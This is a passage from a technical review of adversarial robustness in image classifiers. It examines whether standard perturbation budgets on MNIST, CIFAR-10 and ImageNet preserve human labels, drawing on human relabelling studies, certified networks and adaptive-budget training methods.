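Tramèr and colleagues next tested networks on the digits that people had relabelled, 21 at a budget of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. The table compares each network's standard robust accuracy with how often the network gave the new human label. Binary-ABS is a defence that Lukas Schott and colleagues designed for MNIST.

| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agrees with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agrees with people at 0.4 |
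|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The undefended network, which any standard attack defeats, agreed with people more often than the robust ones did. But its 33% agreement rate amounts to seven of 21 images, and in the 2019 version the undefended network agreed with people on none of the l-infinity images, the same as the robust networks. The single comparison at 0.3 is therefore thin evidence that robust training makes the problem worse.

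In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design at budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the training budget rose, the networks' robust accuracy rose, but they agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

The network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% at 0.3, yet it was more likely than an undefended network to miss a change of label at 0.3 and above. Both results are possible because a network counts as robust at 0.3 only if it keeps its answer on every image in the box, while a single image on which it wrongly keeps its answer is enough for an invariance failure.

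### A certified network that people contradict

The clearest case comes from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which trained MNIST networks whose robustness could be proven. Its method, CROWN-IBP, starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take within the budget and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each value inside the network. A backward pass then tightens the result. This gives a lower bound on the margin by which the score for the correct digit exceeds the score for each other digit. If all nine bounds are positive, no change to the image within the budget can change the network's answer.

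At a budget of 0.4, their best network had a verified error of 12.06%, so the proof held for about 88% of test digits. A 200-step PGD attack produced errors on 9.47%. The network's robust accuracy at 0.4 is therefore between about 88% and 90.5%. This range is unusually narrow, and it is far above the 12% that a perfect human-like reader would score.

Tramèr and colleagues ran the released network, whose certified accuracy they give as 87%, on their own images. On the 100 digits that the program had altered at 0.4, the network gave the original MNIST label 96% of the time but matched the human readers' labels 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the readers' labels 12% of the time.

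None of this contradicts the proof. For each certified digit, the proof establishes that the network gives every image in the box the original image's label, y. The network did so on nearly all of the altered digits, as the proof implies. The calculation does not use O(x*), the label people would give to the altered image. Concluding that the network's unchanging answer is always right requires assuming that the right answer never changes either, and at 0.4 people's answers show that this assumption is false for most digits. In Muthukumar and colleagues' definitions, robust accuracy measures the stability of an answer rather than its correctness.

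People kept the original label on 63% of the program's images and 12% of those altered by hand, and the network agreed with them at exactly those rates. The introduction to the 2020 paper calls 12% no better than chance, but the network gave the original label almost every time rather than guessing.

### Why the test set does not reveal the problem

A network that ignores real changes of meaning still does well on ordinary digits, because the test set contains no images with such changes. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an unlimited supply of them might never include a 1 with a faint bar across the top.

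They also argue that a cleaned dataset contains features that predict the label without defining it, and that withstand large changes. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In general, this count should be of little use for recognizing an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good clue, and it remains one under changes of up to 0.4.

They show the effect in an invented task with two classes, +1 and −1. The first input value is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label by definition. The second value is 1 or −1. In the wider world it matches the label only slightly more often than chance, but in the cleaned data used for training and testing it matches, say, 99% of the time. A classifier that looks only at the second value scores 99%, and no change below 1 can flip its answer, so its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.99 is also 99%. But changing the first value by just over 0.5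 flips the true label without changing the classifier's answer. If an attacker does this to every input, the classifier is right only on the 1% it originally got wrong.

If this explanation is right, more varied training data should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against an attacker who rotates and shifts a digit before adding l-infinity noise. These networks agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained on noise alone. High robust accuracy at large budgets also became harder to reach, as expected if it had depended on such clues. Networks trained this way at large budgets still agreed with people on the relabelled digits less often than an undefended network.

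The attack used in training adds to the difficulty. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) analyses another synthetic dataset and finds that attacks on an ordinary classifier exploit weak, spurious features without changing the true label, whereas attacks on a robust classifier change the feature that determines the label. So as adversarial training makes the classifier more robust, the attack produces more images whose true label has changed, but training still uses the old label.

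### Training on relabelled digits

If people supply the new labels, a network could also learn from these images. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) generated 500 altered digits with Tramèr and colleagues' program, had ten people label them, and used the most common answer as the correct label. The researchers tested on 100 digits that people had altered by hand.

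| Training | Unaltered digits | PGD at 0.3 | Digits altered by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| PGD at 0.3 | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| PGD, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| PGD and relabelled digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of image together worked better than training on one after the other. But the network trained on both together lost ten points against PGD while gaining 13 on the digits altered by hand, and it was still less accurate on those digits than the ordinary network. Human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with labels from the program instead, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

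The results also varied a good deal during training. After 923 rounds, the combined network reached 87% against PGD and 76% on the digits altered by hand, which suggests that stopping at the right moment could help. But choosing the best score after the fact is likely to overstate the method's performance, and training used only 500 images. Rauter and colleagues say that other datasets, networks and budgets still need testing.

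At a fixed budget, training cannot remove all of the trade-off. If an altered digit lies within 0.3 of its original but human readers give it a new label, PGD training at 0.3 still trains the network to predict the old one. No network can match both labels on that digit, however many examples it is trained on.

Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, tried to avoid the conflict by training the network's internal representation so that distances in it reflect which images belong together. Accuracy on label-changing MNIST digits was 87.80%, compared with 85.67% for FGSM training, while accuracy under FGSM stayed near 99%. They call the results preliminary. FGSM is a weak test of robustness, and they report no human check of the labels. Rauter and colleagues later found that labels from the program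 were unreliable.

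## When the budget changes the right answer: CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

On MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can turn a 1 into a 7 by adding a faint stroke to the black background. Photographs have no empty background to draw on, and the usual budgets are much smaller, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Researchers have therefore usually assumed that ε*(x), the smallest change that gives an image a different label, is larger than the budget for almost every photograph. This is often false at budgets of 25/255 and above, and one study suggests it is false for some CIFAR-10 images even at 8/255.

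### Two views of 32/255

In 2018 two groups used almost the same budget but made opposite assumptions about whether it could change an image's true class. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with an l-infinity budget of 0.125, or about 32 levels. They wanted the changes to be visible, and wrote that a budget this large could truly change an image's class, which would make it impossible to train a network against it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used 32 levels on ImageNet photographs and judged that a person with unlimited time would still give each altered picture its original class.

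Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ordinary ImageNet networks at once. Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained to resist attacks of up to 4/255. At the same large budget, attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy copies of the original pictures, while attacks on robust networks often produced pictures that looked like another class. Tsipras and colleagues judged this by eye and did not test other viewers.

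They also list 0.3 on MNIST among the budgets that could change an image's class, although they trained their own MNIST networks at that budget. Their warning about training therefore applies to one of their own experiments, and people's readings of altered digits support the warning.

At 25/255, one of Sharif and colleagues' attacks on a robust network led people to misname most of the CIFAR-10 objects they saw.

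An attacker can make an image show a different object by reusing parts of the original. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) includes an attack at 64/255 that turns a bicycle into a snake by using parts of the bicycle's frame as the snake's body. The original picture supplies most of the shape, so the attacker only has to change the parts that make it look like a bicycle.

### Why attacks on robust networks change the meaning

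Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference between ordinary and robust networks with an invented task that has two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which is either +1 or −1 and matches the correct class 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a small amount η towards the correct class. A single weak feature is almost useless, but if η = 3/√d, the average of all d weak features has the correct sign more than 99% of the time.

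If d is 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, then η is about 0.054. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η, or about 0.11, towards the wrong class makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time. Each shift is about a tenth of the feature's random variation, so the change looks like noise.

A classifier trained against this attacker learns to use the strong feature instead. For any budget below 1, it is right 95% of the time, whether or not it is attacked. To fool it, the attacker has to flip the strong feature, the most conspicuous thing about the input. Real robust networks are less clear-cut, but the same reasoning applies.

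Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the effect on people. They used 224 by 224 pixel photographs of animals in nine groups, such as dogs, frogs and insects. They attacked four networks of the same design, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially at l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Then 119 people on Mechanical Turk saw one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine groups.

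They concentrated on attacks with l2 budgets of up to 30, because random noise of that size does not stop people from recognising the object. Throughout this range, attacks on the ordinary network had very little effect on people, but attacks on the network trained at a budget of 3 were far more effective. With these attacks at a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the attack aimed for a particular group, people chose that group 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph from the target group, cut down to the same budget, had no measurable effect.

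Perturbations of the same l2 length can therefore leave a picture's meaning intact or replace it, depending on which network the attacker used to compute them. Attacks on the network trained with a budget of 3 affected people more than attacks on the networks trained with budgets of 1 or 10.

The percentages probably overstate how clearly people saw the new animal, because the test forced them to pick one of nine groups. Someone who saw only a vague shape might still pick the intended one. When Gaziv and colleagues started some attacks from pure random noise, people chose the target group 70% of the time, even though the pictures for some target groups were often unconvincing.

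An l2 budget of 30 is also much larger than the standard ImageNet budget. The table converts some l2 budgets to the number of levels each value changes by if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

| l2 budget at 224 × 224 | Levels per value if spread evenly | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | Training budget of the network that guided the most effective attacks |
| 6.1 | 4 | Contains every change allowed by 4/255 |
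| 9 | 5.9 | People begin to choose the target group more than 10% of the time |
| 12.2 | 8 | Contains every change allowed by 8/255 |
| 30 | 19.7 | People choose the target group 60% of the time |

A budget of 4/255 allows only changes smaller than those at which the best attack started to move people towards a chosen group, so the standard ImageNet budget looks fairly safe for coarse groups like these. But ImageNet has 1,000 categories, some as similar as two dog breeds, and a test with nine groups cannot show whether 4/255 is safe for those. A better guide for the attack might also find effective changes at smaller budgets. To be misled equally often, people needed changes about twice as large as a second network of the same type did, so the network's weaknesses only partly matched theirs.

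### Influence without a new label

People can respond to a change in a picture without labelling the picture differently. This matters for a budget because the labelling oracle is the answer people agree on when they have a fair chance to look. Someone who misreads a picture only because it appeared for a fraction of a second has made a mistake, and the label hasn't changed.

Elsayed and colleagues deliberately kept viewing time short, showing 38 people a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some pictures carried a change that pushed networks towards the wrong class. Others carried the same change flipped upside down, which has the same size in any norm but no longer matches the picture. In a third test, neither answer was right, so participants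 might have to call an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog either a cat or a dog. The researchers concluded that the changes influenced people's choices.

Elsayed and all six of his colleagues from that study published further experiments with a larger team in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). In a 38-person experiment of the same design, people's error rate was between four and nine percentage points higher on the altered pictures than on the flipped controls. When people could look at pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they liked, the error rate was 13.5% for the altered pictures and 8.9% for the controls. Most people therefore still saw the original animal at 32/255, which supports the judgement that Elsayed and colleagues had made by eye.

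Veerabadran and colleagues then used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, with no time limit. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments. In one, they saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards another class, and had to choose which looked more like a cat. Both copies plainly showed an omelette, so people could not answer by identifying the object. At a budget of two levels, people picked the copy that the networks also rated more cat-like 52% of the time, a small but reliable difference from the 50% expected by chance. A network that the researchers had not used to make the changes picked it 85.3% of the time.

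The influence grew with the budget, but people still made relatively few errors when naming single altered pictures, even at 16/255. This agrees with the earlier finding that attacks on ordinary networks leave the object recognisable at large budgets. In another experiment at 16/255, people found changes made with one type of network more convincing than changes made with another, and the more convincing changes contained more edges. People seem to respond most to changes that alter outlines.

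A biased choice between two pictures of omelettes is evidence that changes within a budget of 2/255 can affect people, but it doesn't count against the budget, because nobody would relabel either picture.

### 727 images at 8/255

The main evidence that perturbations within a standard CIFAR-10 budget can change the correct label comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 71%, while ordinary accuracy is close to 100%. They first asked whether bigger networks and more data would close the gap.

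They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated training images, and fitted the loss L to a formula:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. This form holds when the generated images are as good as real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E, which has a fitted value of 0.48. The researchers also fitted a straight line that converts the loss L into robust accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. A loss of 0.48 gives about 90%, so even unlimited computation would leave the network wrong on about one attacked image in ten.

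They also trained a better network than anyone had before. It classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack at the standard budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. The network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack, and they asked whether people would do any better on those.

Three people classified the 2,629 attacked images, choosing among the ten CIFAR-10 categories and marking each answer as low or higher confidence. After each attacked image they classified the original. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, classified the attacked images as a fourth rater.

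On average, people named about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 named 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. Adding the roughly 1,675 images that the average person got right gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%, almost the same as the limit from the formula.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. They called 39% of the invalid images, about 284, deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. An image labelled "horse" could look like a dog, for example. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, the deceptive images have a new label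 and the ambiguous ones belong to the garbage class.

Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273 in the test set. The network's score changes as follows.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 7,371 / 10,000 = 73.71% | 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 9,046 / 10,000 = 90.46% | about 8,945 / 9,273 = 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

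Both scores rise by about six points after the correction, so the gap between the network and people stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks make networks look further from human performance than they are. That is true if the reader takes human performance to be 100%, but not if the reader uses the researchers' own estimate.

### How much weight the figure can bear

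A large part of the human error had nothing to do with the attack. Robust accuracy counts an image as wrong if the network misclassifies it even without an attack, and this network misclassified 632 of the unaltered test images, about a quarter of the 2,629. Some images were hard for people too. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on attacked images than on the originals. People therefore named about 85% of the originals correctly if the drop is relative, or about 89% if it is in percentage points. The average person would have mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of these images with no attack, so the attack accounts for roughly 560 to 660 of the 954 errors, or about 6% of the test set.

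The same problem affects the figure of 727, because the validity rule depends only on the attacked image. An image that nobody could name even before the attack still counts as one that the attack made invalid. The researchers had collected people's answers on the originals, so they could have excluded such cases.

Other parts of the rule make it easier for an image to count as valid. One confident correct answer is enough, even if both other people saw something else. Including GPT-4 also helped, since its correct answer could be combined with one hesitant human answer to make two. If the same rule were applied to the three people alone, the number of invalid images would stay at 727 or rise. GPT-4's answers are poor evidence of what people see, but including them did not inflate the main result.

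The choice of raters may have biased the result in either direction. All three belonged to the research team, knew that the images had been attacked, and saw a running score of their accuracy and of how often they agreed with the network. Their familiarity with CIFAR-10 and the feedback may have helped them recognize some images despite the changes, which would make the count too low. Knowing what the study might show could have made them readier to see a different animal, which would make it too high. Three raters are also too few to measure agreement well, since "most of the people" means two out of three.

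The estimate of 90.46% is an upper limit, as Bartoldson and colleagues say, because it assumes that people are right on the other 7,371 images. If people misread only 5% of those images, the estimate would fall to about 87% and no longer closely match the formula. The formula is not that precise anyway. A second fitted version gives E as 0.52, which the same straight line converts to about 87%. Both versions' limits are extrapolated from networks whose robust accuracy was in the low seventies or below.

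Some of those 7,371 images may also have label changes that no one looked for. AutoAttack searches only for changes that alter the network's answer, so it would miss invariance failures like the ones Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. The 727 images all come from the network's failures, so removing them can only raise its score. A fair correction would also remove successes on images whose meaning had changed.

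The images came from attacks on one unusually robust network. Attacks on an ordinary network at 8/255 would probably have produced far fewer invalid images, because the perturbations would have looked more like noise. So the count of 727 depends partly on the network, and another robust network would give a different one. But the budget allows the same changes whichever network is used to find them. If a change within the budget clearly alters an image's label, then ε*(x) is at most 8/255 for that image, and any network that is perfectly robust at 8/255 must misclassify the altered version.

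There is therefore strong evidence that label changes exist within the standard CIFAR-10 budget, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. The most cautious count, which includes only the deceptive images, gives about 2.8% of the test set, and counting all invalid images gives 7.3%. Both are far below the rate on MNIST at 0.4, where people relabelled 88% of the digits altered by hand.

### Checks on the finding

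Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their images in an online quiz and offered to share more data so that other people could add to the estimate. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a less formal test with two images attacked within 8/255 against a different robust network. One was a house that the network classified as a road. When the audience at a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, saw the images with a short list of possible classes, they consistently chose the network's answer.

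The short list may explain much of the result. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often anticipate how a machine will label an adversarial image, across many types of picture. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* later found that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly across people and images. It depended on which images the researchers selected and which answers they offered, and it dropped almost to chance when they controlled for these factors. A person who sees a grey smear and must choose between "road" and a few unlikely alternatives may choose "road" because of the colour.

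The three raters at Livermore chose from all ten categories, which reduces this problem. But they could not answer "none of these", so a rater who saw no object still had to name one. A better test would let people describe the picture in their own words, or reject it.

Robust networks do not generally categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet networks, all trained at 4/255, classified differently. Sixty people chose between the two networks' answers for each picture. Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while predictions based on other people's answers matched them over 85% of the time.

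That result is less damning than it sounds. In every pair, one network's answer matched the person's choice and the other's did not, so the four networks had to average 50%. Their individual scores could still have differed widely but did not, so no network stood out as more human-like than the others. The comparison with 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, is more informative. Those networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

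These pictures limit what researchers can conclude from attacks on robust networks. They aren't direct evidence about label changes within 4/255, because they were not small changes to photographs. An attack changes whatever the network relies on, which overlaps only partly with what people rely on. In the Livermore study, 72% of the attacked images that defeated the network were still valid for people. Because the overlap is partial, some changes probably also alter the label for people without any attack on this network finding them.

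### Training on larger budgets without the changed images

Bartoldson and colleagues also applied the weaker ten-step attack they used in training to one of their images, a horse. The result looked like a cross between a horse and a dog, but its training label would still have been "horse". They suggest that researchers could remove such images during training as well as from the benchmark.

Nobody could do this by hand, because their best network trained on 500 million images, each attacked separately against the current network, while the three raters needed several days for 2,629 images. Researchers who want to exclude label changes in training therefore need an automatic substitute for the labelling oracle. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a perfect substitute would already be a perfect classifier.

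*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) aims at robustness to changes that people may notice but that do not alter their answer, with a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Its method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, tries to keep the network's predictions in line with what people would say about the altered image, instead of always training toward the original label. It reports better results than earlier methods at both 16/255 and 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training works less well at 16/255, where Shaeiri and colleagues' network lost accuracy on unaltered images. Conflicting labels may be part of the reason, but their experiments do not separate this from the general difficulty of training against a stronger attacker.

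A benchmark at 16/255 cannot easily measure success at this goal, because a network that correctly changes its answer is marked wrong. The human labels collected for CIFAR-10 so far cover attacks on only a few networks, so evaluating a new network would require new labels.

Robust training also does not prevent the reverse failure. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 images that make them hard for people to recognize but leave the network's correct answer unchanged. The network was right on every image, while a separate recognition program, used as a stand-in for people, was right on only about 49%. Five people in a pilot test also did worse than the network. Adversarial training did not make these changes any harder to produce. The changes are far larger than 8/255, so they fall outside that budget, but a network that keeps answering "cat"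 when no cat is visible has the same kind of stability that raises robust accuracy.

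## Whether one budget can suit every image

Some CIFAR-10 pictures change meaning within 8/255, but there is a good argument that the standard budgets are generally safe. Photographs of different things usually differ greatly. If every cat in a dataset is far from every dog, a much smaller change should leave each cat closer to the cats than to the dogs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes and found them to be at least three times the budgets used in their experiments.

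### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each dataset, on the 0-to-1 scale. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet has nine classes drawn from ImageNet.

| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image |
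|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The box around each image extends ε in every direction, so two boxes can overlap only if their centres are at most 2ε apart. For a budget of 8/255, that distance is 16/255. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 54/255 apart, so their boxes do not overlap.

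The budgets for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet are smaller than the usual ones, but the classes stay separated at the usual budgets too. On MNIST, twice the usual 0.3 is 0.6, which is below 0.737, the smallest distance between training images of different classes. On Restricted ImageNet, twice 16/255 is 0.125, which is below the smallest distance of 0.180. At a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, however, twice the budget is 0.8, so the boxes around at least one pair of training digits from different classes overlap.

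SVHN and Restricted ImageNet both contain pictures that appear twice with different labels, such as one photograph labelled both cat and dog. Including them would make the smallest distance between differently labelled images zero, so Yang and colleagues left them out, along with a few very noisy images.

### Why separation allows a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues prove that when classes are this far apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Their rule gives each image the label of the class with the closest member. If an attacker changes a CIFAR-10 cat by eight levels, the altered image is at most eight levels from the original cat and at least 46 levels from every dog, so its label is still "cat". The same holds for any change below 27 levels.

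In general, if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, the rule gives each class i a score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, X^{(i)})$$

and picks the class with the lowest score. Here X^(i) is the set of all images in class i. For an unaltered image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A change of size r moves each score by at most 1, so in the worst case the correct class ties with another.

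The proof depends on every image that could occur in each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that any closer pairs must be too rare to appear in the test sets. To check that ordinary networks can behave like the rule, they trained some with the test images included. The CIFAR-10 network scored 100% on unaltered test images and 99.99% under PGD at 0.031. They call training on the test images an unfair advantage, and the result shows only that such a network can exist.

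An adversarially trained network that had not seen the test images correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to current training methods rather than the data. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised their best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and stresses the amount of training data.

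### Why separation does not protect the label

Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in a dataset. A budget preserves the label only if every image within that budget of a dataset image shares that image's label, and almost none of these nearby images are in any dataset.

Imagine pictures with only two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, where the correct label is the side with the brighter pixel. A dataset contains three of them:

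| Picture | Left pixel | Right pixel | Correct label | Change that alters the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | left | just over 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | left | just over 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | right | just over 0.1 |

The last column is ε*(x), the smallest change that gives an image a different label. Picture C is 0.8 away from both A and B, so with a budget of 0.2 its box does not overlap theirs. A classifier that outputs "left" whenever the left pixel is above 0.5 labels all three correctly, and no change of up to 0.2 can alter its predictions, so its robust accuracy is 100%.

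But an attacker can change A to 0.75 on the left and 0.85 on the right, moving each pixel by only 0.15. The correct label is now "right", but the classifier still outputs "left". The nearest-class rule also gives "left", because the new picture is 0.15 from A and 0.65 from C.

The same thing happens with real digits. The MNIST boxes at 0.3 do not overlap, yet people see a different digit in some of the images that Tramèr and colleagues altered within that budget. Each image started as a test digit at an l-infinity distance of at least 0.812 from every training digit of another class. After a change of 0.3, it was still at least 0.512 from all of them, so it was closer to the original than to any training example of the digit people now saw.

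The l-infinity distance between two photographs is the largest difference in any single value, and two photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere, even if they show the same kind of object. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the average distance from a training image to the closest one with a different label barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. The smallest distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which they took as a sign that images of the same class are closer together. But 0.125 is still twice the 0.062 needed to keep the boxes apart.

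The same proof implies that a classifier could be accurate and robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 images with randomly assigned labels. Since the proof holds even when the labels are meaningless, it cannot show that a budget preserves meaning.

This also resolves an apparent contradiction with *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, which claims that boxes of eight levels around CIFAR-10 images of different classes overlap. Yang and colleagues' measurements rule this out for the images in the dataset. But the earlier paper's example is a bird whose box contains pictures that look like deer and are not in the training set, and Yang and colleagues did not look for such pictures.

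### Too large for some images, too small for others

No single budget suits all three two-pixel pictures. A's label can change once a perturbation exceeds 0.1, and B's once it exceeds 0.4, so a budget of 0.2 is too large for A and smaller than it could be for B. A budget of 0.1 would preserve the label of every picture, but a robustness test would then leave out changes to B between 0.1 and 0.4, which don't alter its label either.

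Chowdhury and Urner (2021) study a general version of this problem in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*. They prove that if at most 1% of the data lies within a distance r of the true boundary between two classes, the most robust classifier at radius r is at most one percentage point less accurate than the best possible classifier. But for some data, a slightly larger r makes the two classifiers disagree on half of all inputs.

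This can happen with two points that have different labels and each make up half the data. Once the regions around them overlap, no classifier can be right throughout both, so one that always gives the same answer is as robust as any other, although it is wrong half the time.

Chowdhury and Urner also give an example in which a uniform radius is too small. Two points on the left of a plane, at heights 0.9 and 1.1, have different labels, and so do two on the right, at heights 0.9 and 2. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is robust at radius 0.1 for all four points, which is the largest radius possible for the left pair. The right pair allows a radius of 0.55, but a classifier can meet a uniform requirement of 0.1 without moving the boundary there.

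On CIFAR-10, raising a uniform training budget sharply lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Teymourian and colleagues trained networks with their own method and measured accuracies of 87.9% at 4/255, 79.9% at 8/255, 72.2% at 12/255 and 67.7% at 16/255. As with Shaeiri and colleagues' networks, label changes may account for some of this loss.

### Letting the network set each image's budget

Several methods replace the fixed training budget with a separate one for each image. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* starts with a few passes through the data at eight levels for every image. After that, it stores a budget for each image and updates it on every pass:

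1. Attack the image with PGD at 1.9 levels above its stored budget. If the network still gives the correct label, aim for the higher budget.
2. If the network fails, attack at the stored budget, and keep that budget if the network now succeeds.
3. If the network fails again, aim for 1.9 levels below the stored budget.
4. Move the stored budget a tenth of the way towards the new value, and train on the image attacked at that budget. If the network misclassifies even the unaltered image, train on that instead.

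On CIFAR-10, the average budget settled at about 11 levels, with some images well above eight and others below it. A large network trained with these per-image budgets scored 91.3% on unaltered images, compared with 86.9% for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. It also scored higher under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 (46.5% compared with 44.8%), but lower under attacks transferred from another network (58.2% compared with 62.8%).

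In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) call the usual choice of ε "arbitrary". They work with an image's margin, the smallest change to the image that makes the network misclassify it. For each image that the network gets right, their method uses PGD to find a direction of attack, then searches along that direction for the point where the network's answer changes. Training on that point pushes the network's boundary further from the image, until the margin reaches a chosen cap.

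Ding and colleagues also explain how a fixed budget can fail. Adversarial training raises a lower bound on an image's margin if the budget is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound if the budget is larger, in which case the margin itself may not grow. In a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 37.8% had margins below 0.05 after training with a fixed l2 budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after training with the max-margin method.

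| CIFAR-10 training method | Unaltered images | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed budget of 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Fixed budget of 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Max-margin, cap of 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

On unaltered images and under perturbations of 8/255, the max-margin network was about as accurate as the network trained at 8/255. It was more accurate at 16/255. Max-margin training with a cap of 32/255 did no harm, while training at a fixed 24/255 produced a network that did little better than guessing. But TRADES, which uses one budget for all images and weighs accuracy and stability separately, was nearly six percentage points more accurate than the max-margin network at 8/255.

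*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) gives each image its own budget, starting at zero. On every training pass, the method attacks the image slightly beyond its current budget and raises the budget if the network still classifies it correctly. The network trains on the same attacked image, so finding the budget needs no extra attack and adds almost no computation. Cheng and colleagues found that adaptive budgets alone did not work well, so they also softened the target labels, which trains the network to give less certain answers for images with larger budgets.

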